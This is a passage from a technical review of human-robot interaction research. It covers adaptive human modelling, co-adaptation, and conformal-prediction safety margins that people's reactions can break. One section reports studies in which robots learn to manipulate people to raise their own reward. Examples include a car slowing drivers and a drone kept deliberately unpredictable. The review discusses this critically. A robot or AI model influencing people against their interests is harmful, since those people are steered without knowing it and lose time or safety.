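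In Fisac and colleagues' example, a drone flies at up to 0.25 metres per second in a room 3.66 metres wide, while a person walks at about 1 metre per second. Within two seconds, a person in the middle of the room could reach almost any part of it. The planner accepts a collision probability of at most 1%, so a very uncertain forecast can leave the drone with few places to go, a trade-off between safety and progress that Fisac and colleagues acknowledge. They use only about ten values of $\beta$ to keep the updates fast, and report that this is enough for a significant improvement over a fixed value. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) pursues faster inference of this kind with hardware acceleration.

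The method assumes that the person does not react to the robot, which may be reasonable for a small drone that keeps out of the way. When a person is beside a robot arm, the surprising action may be a reaction to the arm. If the arm then hesitates, the person may hesitate too, which lowers the robot's confidence further. A low $\beta$ also does not indicate what the person will do instead.

### Learning about one person during the task

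To be more useful than a cautious robot, a robot has to work out how its partner differs from other people. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) presents PALM, which summarises each partner as a short list of numbers. The robot infers these numbers while it works with someone and uses them to choose its actions. GAMMA also describes players this way, but uses the descriptions to create practice partners.

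In one of their simulated tasks, a wheelchair-mounted arm scratches an itch for a person with limited movement. The robot is not told where the itch is, so it has to infer this from how the person moves. One network takes the last four time steps of the interaction and outputs a description $z$, made up of four numbers. A second network predicts the person's next movement from $z$. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction plus a penalty, like the one in GAMMA, that keeps the descriptions close to a standard normal distribution. The robot's policy takes $z$ as an input and is trained at the same time.

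Some earlier methods learned such descriptions by predicting the robot's reward. A program can calculate the reward in simulation, but nobody scores each movement of a robot that is scratching a real person's arm. The robot can observe how the person moves, so PALM can keep training after deployment. He and colleagues collect 150 seconds of interaction with a new partner and adjust the networks in one to five small steps.

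They tested PALM on simulated people outside its training range. For the itch task, they trained it with itches in three of four areas of the arm and tested it on the fourth. In a simpler task, a robot arm pushes someone towards a target whose direction only that person knows, and they tested it on directions missing from training. The table compares PALM with a recurrent network that receives the same kind of history but learns no separate description. Rewards are relative to those of an oracle, which scores 1.

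| Task | PALM, familiar partners | PALM, unfamiliar partners | Recurrent network, familiar partners | Recurrent network, unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards a hidden target | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Itch along a line on the arm | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Itch anywhere on the arm | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Itch anywhere, people more or less active | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

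PALM led in every task with unfamiliar partners, although its lead in the first was only about as large as the spread between runs. In that task, its reward fell by almost half when the partner was unfamiliar. In the last task, where the simulated people varied most, it earned only a quarter of the oracle's reward. He et al. say that PALM works best with people similar to those in training and would probably fail with an adversarial person. The simulated people had fixed traits, so the test does not show whether PALM could adapt to someone who changes in response to the robot.

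A robot may stand idle while a large network is retrained. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by updating only a small linear model during the task. A large network, trained beforehand on simulated people with many different preferences, supplies the small model's starting weights for each new user. In the paper's simulated task, a person picks up an object, the robot decides where to put it, and the person moves it if the robot got it wrong. Each correction gives the small model a new example.

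For instance, let $w$ be the weight for putting blue cups on the bottom shelf, so that the robot does this with probability $\sigma(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. When the user moves a cup to the bottom shelf, logistic regression changes the weight to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(w)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If $w$ starts at −1, the probability is 27%. With a step size of 2, one correction raises it to 61%, enough for the robot to favour the bottom shelf next time. With a step size of 0.5, the robot needs four corrections. The larger step follows a change of mind quickly, but it also makes the robot follow a single careless placement.

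Newman and colleagues report that their method made better first guesses than a small model without the large network's help. It did about as well as a large network that kept training during the task, while using far less computation. This held whether preferences stayed fixed or drifted.

In the simulation, the person corrects every mistake. A real user may leave a cup in the wrong place because moving it isn't worth the effort, and the robot would count this as approval. Newman and colleagues also cite evidence that a robot's help can affect people's final decisions, so even sincere approval may partly reflect the robot's suggestion. Frequent updating does not guarantee success either, since STREAK learned continually and still more than doubled the work of Patel and Chernova's language-model user.

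### Detecting a change in the middle of a task

A partner can also change behaviour abruptly, for example by starting to compete for objects they had been handing over. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot can detect such a change, using a simulation with two robot arms. One arm picks up and places objects. The other stands in for the partner and either helps, competes for the object, blocks the way or barely moves. At a random moment, it switches to another of these behaviours.

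Naik and colleagues' detector, UA-ToM, predicts the partner's next movement and compares it with what the partner does. Just after a switch in the partner's behaviour, the prediction error more than doubles, which sharply changes the detector's running estimate of that behaviour. The estimate then settles over about ten 50-millisecond steps. Removing the error signal lowered the detector's F1 score from 0.558 to 0.121, though they ran this test only once.

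UA-ToM detected 85.7% of switches within three steps (150 milliseconds), compared with 82.5% for a standard transformer and 33.2% for an older kind of recurrent network. Naik and colleagues write that every method detected all switches within five steps, but they also give average delays of 9.9 steps for UA-ToM and 12.4 for the recurrent network. These claims cannot both be true of the same test. UA-ToM's F1 score of 0.558 suggests many false alarms. If it caught 85.7% of the switches in the test that produced this score, only about 41% of its alarms were correct.

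The table shows how detection affected safety. A collision here means the two grippers came within 10 centimetres of each other, and all figures are averages per episode. Mamba and LIAM are two of the other detectors.

| | Collisions after the switch, 200-step episodes | Collisions after the switch, 300-step episodes | Steps within 15 cm after the switch, 300-step episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | 2.34 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
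| UA-ToM | 1.01 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Mamba | 1.11 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| LIAM | 0.99 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| Robot told when the switch happens | 1.07 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

Detection cut collisions by about half in the shorter episodes, which Naik and colleagues present as their main safety result. But the speed of detection made little difference. The robot using the slow recurrent network had 1.15 collisions, compared with 1.07 for the robot that was told about the switch.

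The benefit of detection disappeared in the longer episodes. The robot without detection did about as well as UA-ToM, and better than Mamba and LIAM, which each detected more than 97% of the switches. Naik and colleagues do not discuss this result. It suggests that how the robot responds to a detected switch matters at least as much as detecting it. The partners were also scripted arms with four distinct behaviours, and they switched between them regardless of what the robot did. A person losing patience with a robot may change behaviour more gradually, and in response to something the robot did.

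### When both partners keep adapting

A robot that adapts quickly can make coordination harder. Suppose the robot and the person at the shelf both reach for the can. Each sees that the pepper was free and goes for it next time, so they clash again, and then both return to the can. Each responds sensibly to what the other did last, but by then the other has changed too.

If the person switches after a clash with probability $q_H$ and the robot with probability $q_R$, the next attempt succeeds when exactly one of them switches. This has probability

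$$q_H(1-q_R) + q_R(1-q_H)$$

If both switch 90% of the time, the probability that their next attempt avoids a clash is 18%, and they need between five and six more attempts on average. If the robot always stays and the person still switches 90% of the time, the probability is 90%. So a robot that has learned that people usually switch should stay. But if the person has learned that the robot usually switches, they will stay too, and the two will clash again.

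To escape such a chase, a robot has to predict how the person's next choice depends on its own last one. The method LILI, from *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), learns this over repeated encounters. It assumes that a person follows one strategy $z^i$ throughout encounter $i$ and then changes it according to some rule. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, write the rule as

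$$z^{i+1} = f_p(z^i, \tau^i)$$

where $\tau^i$ is what the robot experienced in encounter $i$. At the shelf, $z$ could be the object the person goes for, and $f_p$ the rule that they switch after a clash. The robot observes neither. It learns from its own movements and rewards, and chooses actions that earn the most over many encounters. It may therefore act now in a way that leads the person to a more convenient strategy next time.

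LILI assumes that everyone follows the same rule. Parekh and Losey's method, RILI, lets the rule differ between people and change over time, as the subscript $p$ indicates. They compared the two methods in a game of tag in which people hid on the edge of a circle and a virtual robot tried to reach them. The robot started with no experience and kept learning from one participant to the next. Over 15,000 rounds per method with 22 people, the robot caught people 37% more often with RILI than with LILI.

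RILI also seemed to influence where people hid. The robot began each round in the upper half of the circle, so it could catch people more easily there. In the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. But 15,000 rounds among 22 people is about 680 each, so if everyone played equally long, the last 1,000 came from only two people, and the result may reflect their habits rather than RILI's influence.

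A robot cannot practise for thousands of rounds with each new user, so in a second study Parekh and Losey trained a robot arm on 10,000 encounters with a simulated partner before testing it with people. The simulated partner sometimes copied the robot's last choice, sometimes avoided it and sometimes ignored it. Eleven people then each had 30 encounters with each method. In every encounter, the person chose one of five coloured blocks, and the robot tried to choose the same one without being told which. RILI matched more blocks than LILI for 10 of the 11 people.

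LILI chose the middle block 86.7% of the time. The robot's reward depends on how close its guess is, so the middle is a safe choice when it cannot predict the person. Two participants copied the robot's last choice, so with LILI they soon settled on the middle block too. LILI hardly adapted, which made its choices stable enough for these two participants to adapt to, although they still matched RILI's choices more often.

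The block study provides little evidence about people who change their rule, because Parekh and Losey asked participants to keep to one pattern throughout. They tested new rules in simulation, using four ways of dodging the robot that people had suggested in a survey. Every method did worse at first. RILI returned almost to the level of an oracle within 1,000 rounds, while LILI recovered only to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. A thousand rounds may be acceptable in a simulated game, but it is a long time for a person to wait for a kitchen robot to adapt.

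### Influence that wears off

LILI and RILI learn by interacting with a partner. The method in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead learns from recordings of pairs of people. It combines pieces of behaviour from different recordings into strategies that none of the recorded people used. In the paper's cooking example, the robot can work out that placing a plate next to someone may prompt them to start serving the food.

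This approach avoids long practice with real users, but it has the same problems as learning from recorded pairs. A recorded partner may have put down the plate because the other person was already about to serve. A person may also ignore a plate that a robot puts down, or get irritated if the robot does this repeatedly.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a robot's influence on people wears off in driving. A simulated autonomous car was programmed to slow people down, on the assumption that they would always make the best response to its plan. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield to the car or pass it, and ten drove a simulator with a steering wheel. Everyone met the car 36 times, in three kinds of traffic.

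At first the car often got people to yield or slow down. By the end, online participants passed it significantly more often and the drivers covered significantly more distance. The drivers had practised without the car until they consistently reached expert scores, so the change probably came from learning what the car would do rather than from improved driving skill.

The team's framework therefore models change at two speeds:

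$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

As before, $z$ is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The new variable $\phi$ is the rule they use to change it, such as slowing down when the car cuts in. After the car has cut in many times, $\phi$ may change so that the driver speeds up instead. The robot observes neither variable, so it keeps probabilities for both and plans for how both will change. Sagheb and colleagues show that LILI and similar methods are special cases in which $\phi$ never changes. RILI allows the rule to change, but treats the changes as random rather than as a response to the robot.

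In a second driving study, 20 people each drove 60 times with each of three methods: the full method, the earlier method, and the earlier method with random noise added to the car's actions. At the end, the car using the full method still slowed people down or crossed in front of them, whereas the other two methods had lost much of their influence. The reported p-values probably overstate the certainty of this result, because the tests appear to treat the drives as independent even though they came from only 20 people.

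Participants found the car with the full method harder to predict than either alternative, and this may be how it kept its influence. Sagheb and colleagues deliberately made a drone unpredictable by rewarding it for keeping people uncertain about its objective. As a result, it switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close. Eleven people each crossed the drone's path 25 times with this version and 25 times with the earlier method, and the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away from them.

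A little uncertainty can be enough to make people wait. Suppose waiting for the drone takes 2 seconds, and a near miss feels as bad as losing 10 seconds. A person should then wait whenever they think there is more than a 20% chance that the drone will come too close.

Unpredictability will often hurt collaboration. Two partners clearing a shelf both benefit if each can tell what the other will do, whereas a drone and a walker who want the same space have partly opposed interests. In Pandya and colleagues' diamond game, the team collected the most with the naive robot, whose choices people could see at once and work around.

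These studies are also short compared with living with a household robot. The 25 or 30 encounters that Sagheb and colleagues call "long-term" took place within an experiment rather than over weeks of ordinary use. In Hata and colleagues' study, blind museum visitors kept changing how they used their guide robot over three weeks, even though the robot was not designed to change their behaviour.

### The objection that influence is manipulation

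Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's policy influential if it changes what people do and earns the robot a higher reward. The definition does not require people to benefit, and in the driving studies they were not meant to. Participants scored points for making progress along the road, while the car earned reward for slowing them down and avoiding collisions. This could be called manipulation, and Sagheb and colleagues use the word "manipulate" themselves.

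They reply that robots will influence people whether or not anyone plans for it. A car that always gives way may teach drivers to be aggressive around it, and a car that keeps cutting in may provoke them. Influence is also often necessary, for instance when a car has to edge into a lane before anyone will let it in. They argue that because uncontrolled influence can do harm, robots should consider and regulate their long-term effects on people.

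This is a good reason for a robot to predict its influence on a person, but not to use that influence to maximise its own reward. Engineers could give the same human model to a robot that tries to serve the person's goals or to change the person as little as possible. The driving study shows how much the choice of reward matters. Sagheb and colleagues describe the slower driving as defensive, but the car's reward depended only on the person's speed and collisions, so it would have been higher still if the person had stopped in the road.

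Parekh and Losey point out that RILI learns to influence people as it maximizes the robot's reward, without anyone programming it to do so. This makes unwanted influence harder to spot. In the block study, the robot received a bonus when people chose the block on their right, which was easiest for the arm to reach. A factory robot with a similar bonus could gradually shift the awkward reaching to its human partner without any engineer intending it.

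Giving the robot the person's own goals, as Newman and colleagues do, removes the open conflict but does not fully solve the problem if the robot learns those goals from corrections. If a robot keeps putting cups on the top shelf, the user may get tired of correcting it and stop. The robot's records would then look the same as if the user were satisfied.

It also matters whether the influence would still work if people knew about it. Pandya and colleagues' proactive robot steered undecided people towards the division of goals with the shortest total distance, and most people would probably go along with that if they were told. The drone's influence depended on people not knowing its objective. Anyone who knew that it always gave way in the end would have had little reason to wait.

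## Can safety guarantees hold when people react to the robot?

A robot that predicts people poorly can still be safe if it keeps a safety margin large enough to cover its usual forecast errors. Conformal prediction calculates this margin from past errors, but its guarantee can fail when the margin changes how the robot moves and people react to the new movement. Researchers can restore a guarantee by limiting how strongly people may react, or by accepting one that holds only on average. So far the main studies have tested this in simulation and on recordings, not with people reacting to the robot.

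### A margin from past errors

Suppose engineers record 99 reaches at the shelf and measure how far the person's hand strayed from the forecast each time. They want a margin that the next error has at most a 10% chance of exceeding. Conformal prediction sorts the 99 errors and uses the 90th smallest as the margin. If that error is 8 centimetres, the robot arm stays at least 8 centimetres away from the hand's forecast position.

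To see why this works, add the next error to the other 99. If the order of the errors carries no information, the new one is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It falls within the margin if it is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. For $K$ recorded errors and a failure probability $\delta$, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the rank of the error to use as

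$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The rule works for any forecaster and any distribution of errors, though a bad forecaster will need a wide margin. It also needs enough data. Nine errors are enough for a failure probability of 10%, but a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999.

The 90% figure is an average over all the sets of 99 errors that engineers might have recorded. By chance, the errors in one set may be unusually small. About one set in 20 gives a margin that covers less than 85% of future errors.

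A robot makes many forecasts during a single reach, and errors a tenth of a second apart are closely related. Researchers therefore often use only the largest error from each run, so that one run counts as one observation.

### How the margin changes the errors

The rank argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent errors from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. But if a person grows wary of the arm, later errors tend to differ from earlier ones, so the errors are no longer exchangeable.

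The robot can break this condition by using its margin. Suppose the engineers recorded the 99 errors while the arm took the shortest path. With the 8-centimetre margin, the arm takes a wider path, and people who used to wait now reach into the gap. If half of their movements stray more than 8 centimetres from the forecast, the margin covers 50% of errors instead of 90%. People may instead find the wider path easier to anticipate and become more predictable, in which case the margin is larger than necessary and slows the robot.

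Some recent methods leave this problem open. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) presents a safety filter whose guarantee assumes that the agents' actions do not affect the distribution, and acknowledges that the guarantee may fail if they do. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) relies on recorded data in several places and expects its method to perform worse if behaviour shifts in use. Even in the paper's own tests, the robot did not exactly meet its 99% safety target, which the paper attributes to an imperfect network for estimating the margin.

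### Recalibrate, redeploy and repeat

An obvious response is to measure the errors again with the new margin in place. *Who Moved My Distribution?*, by Binny and Dixit, turns this into a procedure:

1. Run the robot with its current margin, which is zero at first, and record 250 interactions.
2. For each interaction, find the largest error among the forecasts that look one step ahead, then among those that look two steps ahead, and so on up to ten.
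3. Use conformal prediction to calculate a new margin for each of the ten steps.
4. Move the old margin most of the way towards the new one (80% or 90% in the experiments).
5. Repeat until the margin hardly changes.

Let $\mathcal{D}^{(r)}$ be the distribution of everyone's movements in round $r$. Conformal prediction, written $CP$, turns this distribution into a margin, and running the robot with that margin, written $F$, produces the next distribution:

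$$\mathcal{D}^{(r+1)} = F\big(CP(\mathcal{D}^{(r)})\big)$$

The proof that this loop settles needs two constants. $L_{CP}$ is the most that the margin can change when the distribution changes by one unit, and $L_{MPC}$ is the most that the distribution can change when the margin changes by one unit. If

$$L_{MPC}\cdot L_{CP} < 1$$

then each round brings any two starting distributions closer together, and the loop converges to a single distribution from any start. The final margin covers the errors that people make in response to that margin, much as a stable model in performative prediction fits the behaviour it causes.

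With a single number for the margin, the loop is easy to follow. Suppose that when the robot uses a margin of $q$ metres, people's errors call for a margin of

$$q' = 0.4 + 0.5\,q$$

Starting from zero, successive rounds give margins of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 metres, and the margin settles at 0.8. The guarantee holds only once the margin has settled, because every earlier margin is too small. At 0.4 metres, for example, people's errors already require a margin of 0.6.

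If the slope is 1.2 instead of 0.5, each extra centimetre of margin causes errors that require another 1.2 centimetres. The margin grows to almost 4 metres after six rounds and never settles. Moving only 80% of the way to the newly calculated margin in each round lowers the slope to 1.16, so the margin still keeps growing. Smaller steps help if the loop overshoots. With a slope of −1.2, a margin that is too wide is followed by one that is too narrow by an even larger amount. Moving 80% of the way changes that slope to −0.76, and the margin settles.

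Better statistics cannot fully remove this limit. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) considers all environments in which behaviour changes by at most $L$ times as much as the model. It proves that when $L$ is 1 or more, any procedure with finite data will, in at least one of these environments, either miss its coverage target at equilibrium or output a set that contains every possible answer. For a robot arm, such a set would mean keeping clear of the whole shelf. The paper also shows that if training stops within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium, fresh calibration data give the promised coverage there, apart from a penalty of order $L\varepsilon$ and the usual error from limited data.

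### Small shifts that move the margin a long way

The convergence proof assumes that a small change in behaviour changes the margin only a little. This assumption fails if every error is either 0 or 1. When 9% of the errors are 1, a margin of 0 keeps the failure probability within 10%, but when 11% are 1, the margin has to be 1. Binny and Dixit measure changes in behaviour by the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of probability moved by how far it moves. Here 2% of the probability moves a distance of 1, so the behaviour changes by 0.02 and the margin changes by 50 times as much. If the share of ones goes from 9.99% to 10.01%, the ratio is 5,000. The ratio grows without limit as the two shares approach 10%, so no finite $L_{CP}$ is large enough.

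Binny and Dixit argue that under mild conditions $L_{CP}$ is at most 1. This holds when every error changes slightly, because the margin can't move by a centimetre unless some errors change by at least that much. But the Wasserstein distance is an average, so it is also small when only a few errors change a lot.

Collaboration often produces the second kind of error. At the shelf, the person takes either the object the robot predicted, with an error near zero, or the other one, perhaps 40 centimetres away. Suppose that 12% of people take the other object when the arm moves in close, so the margin has to be 40 centimetres. With that margin the arm stays farther back, only 5% of people take the other object, and the recalculated margin drops to nearly zero. If engineers adopt each new margin in full, the margin keeps alternating between these two values.

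They could keep the margin at 40 centimetres, which is wide enough whichever object the person takes. A margin is safe if it covers the errors that occur when the robot uses it. Convergence matters for finding a margin no larger than necessary.

The assumption behind the other constant, $L_{MPC}$, can fail too. Binny and Dixit justify it for planners whose constraints change smoothly, without abrupt switching. But a robot passing a person on the left or right will switch sides if a slightly wider margin closes the gap it was using, and the person may then react quite differently.

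### What the loop achieved in simulation

Binny and Dixit tested the procedure on simulated vehicles that started around a circle and mostly had to cross to the far side. Only the robot used a margin in the test with two vehicles, but all the vehicles used one in the test with three. Each method had 200 test runs, and a run succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided. "Missed" in the table is the share of forecasts where the true position fell outside the margin. The team wanted to keep this share below 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

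| | Missed, 2 vehicles | Collisions | Success | Missed, 3 vehicles | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Margin set once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated recalibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibration and retrained forecaster | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

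The paper reports a gain of up to 9.6%, which is the relative increase from 88.5% to 97.0% with three vehicles, or 8.5 percentage points. The method that achieved this also retrained the forecaster in every round. Recalibration alone succeeded slightly less often than setting the margin once, and its miss rate was slightly above the intended 10%.

A margin set once was far too wide in the test with two vehicles and much too narrow in the test with three. With two vehicles, it missed almost nothing and there were no collisions. Its success rate was lower because vehicles blocked each other until time ran out, so in this test the repeated methods improved speed rather than safety. Engineers could not have corrected the problem by adding a bit to every margin, since they would not have known which case they were in.

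The recalibration loop also did not always settle. The margins began to change again when Binny and Dixit kept recalibrating with three vehicles after the stopping rule had been met, and they describe the fixed point as unstable. Success was 89.5% after the second round, 81.0% after the third and 87.5% after the fourth. A margin that hardly changes from one round to the next may therefore still change in later rounds.

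The other vehicles all ran planning software, so the study provides no direct evidence about people. Binny and Dixit list tests on physical robots as future work.

### Allowing for the reaction in advance

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that aims to keep every round safe, not just the last. It starts with a margin already wide enough to be safe and reduces it in steps. Before each step, it adds an allowance for how much others might react to the change. The method borrows from adversarially robust conformal prediction, which widens a margin to cover the worst disturbance of a limited size. Here the disturbance is the reaction to the robot's new plan.

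Let $r_j$ be the margin in round $j$ and $q_j$ the margin that the errors in that round call for. Let $\kappa$ be the most that anyone's path can change for each metre of change in the margin. The next margin then has to satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j|$$

When the current margin is wider than necessary, the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa\, r_j}{1+\kappa}$$

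In the team's simulation of small drones, the first margin was 8 metres, the measured errors required 1.31 metres, and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore $(1.31 + 0.6\times 8)/1.6 = 3.82$ metres, and by the fifth round it had fallen to about 1 metre. If a margin is too narrow and $\kappa$ is 1 or more, no wider margin satisfies the inequality, because each increase requires an allowance at least as large as the increase.

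The guarantee covers each round separately. With 95% confidence in the calibration data, the robot is safe with at least 90% probability, provided it can find a plan that respects the margin. The margins are proven to converge only when $\kappa$ is below one third. The drone simulation was outside that range, but its margins still settled.

The guarantee applies to a robot that fixes its whole sequence of movements before the run. At the shelf, the arm would have to complete its reach without responding to where the person's hand went, which few engineers would want in a robot working beside a person. The first margin could also leave the arm no way to reach either object in such a small space, because it has to be wide enough for anything the person might do.

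In their other simulation, a car and a pedestrian are represented as points moving for five seconds. The pedestrian drifts away from the car according to a formula, and the forecaster is designed to ignore this reaction. With the added allowance, the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres and kept its 90% coverage throughout. Without the allowance, recalibration caused coverage to fall almost to zero in the early rounds before it recovered. Coverage also collapsed when the margin was set only once. This is the clearest evidence that recalibrating without the allowance can be unsafe before it reaches a good margin. In the drone simulation, by contrast, every method avoided all collisions, because the other drones had learned to fly among cautious neighbours and reacted little to the changes.

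The weak point of the guarantee is $\kappa$, the sensitivity of people's reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues bound it by assuming that a small difference in position or movement can grow by at most a fixed factor at each time step. For their pedestrian formula, that factor is about 1.08 if the car stays at least 0.8 metres away. Over 50 steps, the bound then allows a change of 1 metre per second in the car's velocity to move the pedestrian by about 190 metres, although the pedestrian can walk less than 10 metres in that time. A margin based on this bound would hardly shrink. The simulated margin shrank within a few rounds, so it presumably relied on a much lower estimate of $\kappa$. The paper allows this, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the estimate.

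There may be no such number for people. A tiny difference in how the arm starts moving could make someone reach for the pepper instead of the can, which moves their hand 40 centimetres. The walkers who gave way to a robot that held its course also changed who went first, which is a discrete change. An allowance for smooth reactions doesn't cover such changes unless it is large enough to cover both choices.

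*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same principle to several agents whose margins all change. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025), the robot instead simulates how people would respond to each new plan, recalculates the margins from the simulation, and revises the plan before it moves. This avoids exposing people to a robot with a bad margin, but the simulated people have to respond as real ones do. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also object that this method's guarantee holds only if the revisions converge, which they may not.

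### A promise about the average

Adaptive conformal methods give up the guarantee for each forecast and adjust the margin after every observation. The simplest version, quantile tracking, uses the rule

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the person moved outside the margin and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target share of misses and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 10 centimetres, a miss widens the margin by 9 centimetres and a hit narrows it by 1. The margin stays level only if there is one miss for every nine hits.

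Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, prove that over any $W$ successive forecasts

$$\text{share of misses} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{B+\eta}{\eta\,W}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible error. If $B$ is 50 centimetres, the limit is 16% for 100 forecasts and 10.6% for 1,000. The proof only adds up the changes in the margin, so it holds for every possible sequence of errors, including one in which people react to the robot. That makes adaptive methods attractive in crowds, where, as *CoCoNav* (2026) observes, forecast errors change with the surrounding scene.

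However, the misses may all come at the worst moments. Suppose a robot makes ten forecasts a second. The person stands still for 4.5 seconds and the forecasts are perfect, so the margin shrinks by 45 centimetres. Then the person reaches across the arm for half a second, and all five forecasts are off by 50 centimetres. If the margin was zero when the reach began, it grows to 9, 18, 27 and 36 centimetres during the reach, always less than the 50 needed, and is back at 45 when the person next stands still. If this cycle repeats, the robot meets its 10% target exactly, but its margin is too small for every forecast made while the person is reaching.

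A guarantee about misses also does not ensure that the robot behaves safely. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the policy is "eventually safe", meaning that the share of misses falls below the target if the margin stays above some level for long enough. A car can meet this condition by slowing down, which makes the traffic easier to predict. Slowing down is less certain to work for a robot arm beside a person, because the arm's hesitation may make the person hesitate too. The same can happen with robots that become cautious whenever their confidence drops.

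They tested a simulated car that switches from a fast policy to a safe one when its forecast plus the margin indicates danger. Each run lasted up to 40 seconds, among 50 other simulated cars. The policies were trained to drive at 20 to 30 metres per second, and in the hardest test the car could go up to 50. In that test, the fast policy lasted 13.3 seconds on average and the switching car lasted 34.9, but the switching car drove at 25 metres per second instead of 36. A policy trained with the margin as an additional input lasted only 20.1 seconds, so it used the warning less well than the fixed switching rule did. The team's physical test had no human partner. A four-legged robot followed a path and changed its speed to keep its camera-based position estimate accurate.

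*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) tested an adaptive method with a person. The robot arm learns a task from a human operator and uses its margin to decide when to ask for help. Because the operator doesn't correct every movement, the method updates the margin only after a correction, and divides each update by the probability of receiving one. If that probability is 20%, each update is five times its usual size.

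The operator first gave the arm 50 demonstrations of wiping a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes, then later switched to a zigzag. The margin widened, the robot asked for help more often, and after retraining it made a clearer zigzag than with two of the three comparison methods. This is evidence that an adaptive margin can detect a change in a real person's behaviour. But the researchers planned the change, so it was not a reaction to the robot, and the operator was teaching the robot, not working alongside it. Zhao and colleagues also caution that their guarantee applies over the long run, whereas robots usually run for a limited time.

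### Training against harmful movements

Instead of adding a margin to a forecast, engineers can train the forecaster to predict dangerous movements that are rare in the recordings. Kedia, Dan and Choudhury (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning*, set this up as a game between a forecaster and a planner. (INTERACT comes from a separate paper.) The forecaster looks for human movements that make the robot's plan cost more than the plan of a demonstrator in the same situation. The planner tries to reduce this difference:

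$$\max_{\theta}\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[c(\hat\xi_R,\hat\xi_H) - c(\xi_R,\hat\xi_H)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P)\big] \le \delta$$

Here $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the forecaster and the planner, $c$ is the cost, $\hat\xi_H$ is the forecast movement, $\hat\xi_R$ is the robot's plan and $\xi_R$ is the demonstrator's. The limit $\delta$ keeps the forecasts $P_\theta$ close to the recorded behaviour $P$. As with regret, an error matters only if it affects the cost.

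Suppose that in 1% of recorded reaches, the person's hand suddenly turns back towards the can. The robot's penalty is 100 for a collision and 2 for waiting. With an accurate forecast, the expected penalty for reaching past the hand is 1, so the robot reaches. With a limit of about 0.04, the adversarial forecaster can raise the probability of a turn to 5%. The expected penalty for reaching is then 5, so the robot learns to wait.

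If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the game's equilibrium, the robot's average cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $\varepsilon$. This does not bound the probability of a collision, and the demonstrator may itself be unsafe. The guarantee also holds only for the trained planner, in the kinds of situation that the recordings cover.

In principle, the guarantee extends to live people whose behaviour stays within the limit. But the limit in the formula rules out any movement that has zero probability in the recorded behaviour. If nobody in the recordings stepped back from their partner, the forecaster cannot predict that movement, even if people are likely to make it beside a robot. The training algorithm is less strict. It penalises the forecaster for giving low probability to recorded movements, but still allows it to give some probability to new ones.

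Kedia and colleagues tested the planner on five simulated pedestrians who ignored the robot and on recordings of real pedestrians. Its plans had a lower average collision cost than an ordinary planner's when checked against what the pedestrians did. The adversarial forecasts were slightly less accurate, with an average displacement error of 0.274 in the simulator against 0.268 for the ordinary forecaster. None of these pedestrians could react to the plans, and the team leaves tests with people who suddenly change their goals to future work.

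### The cost of calibrating beside people

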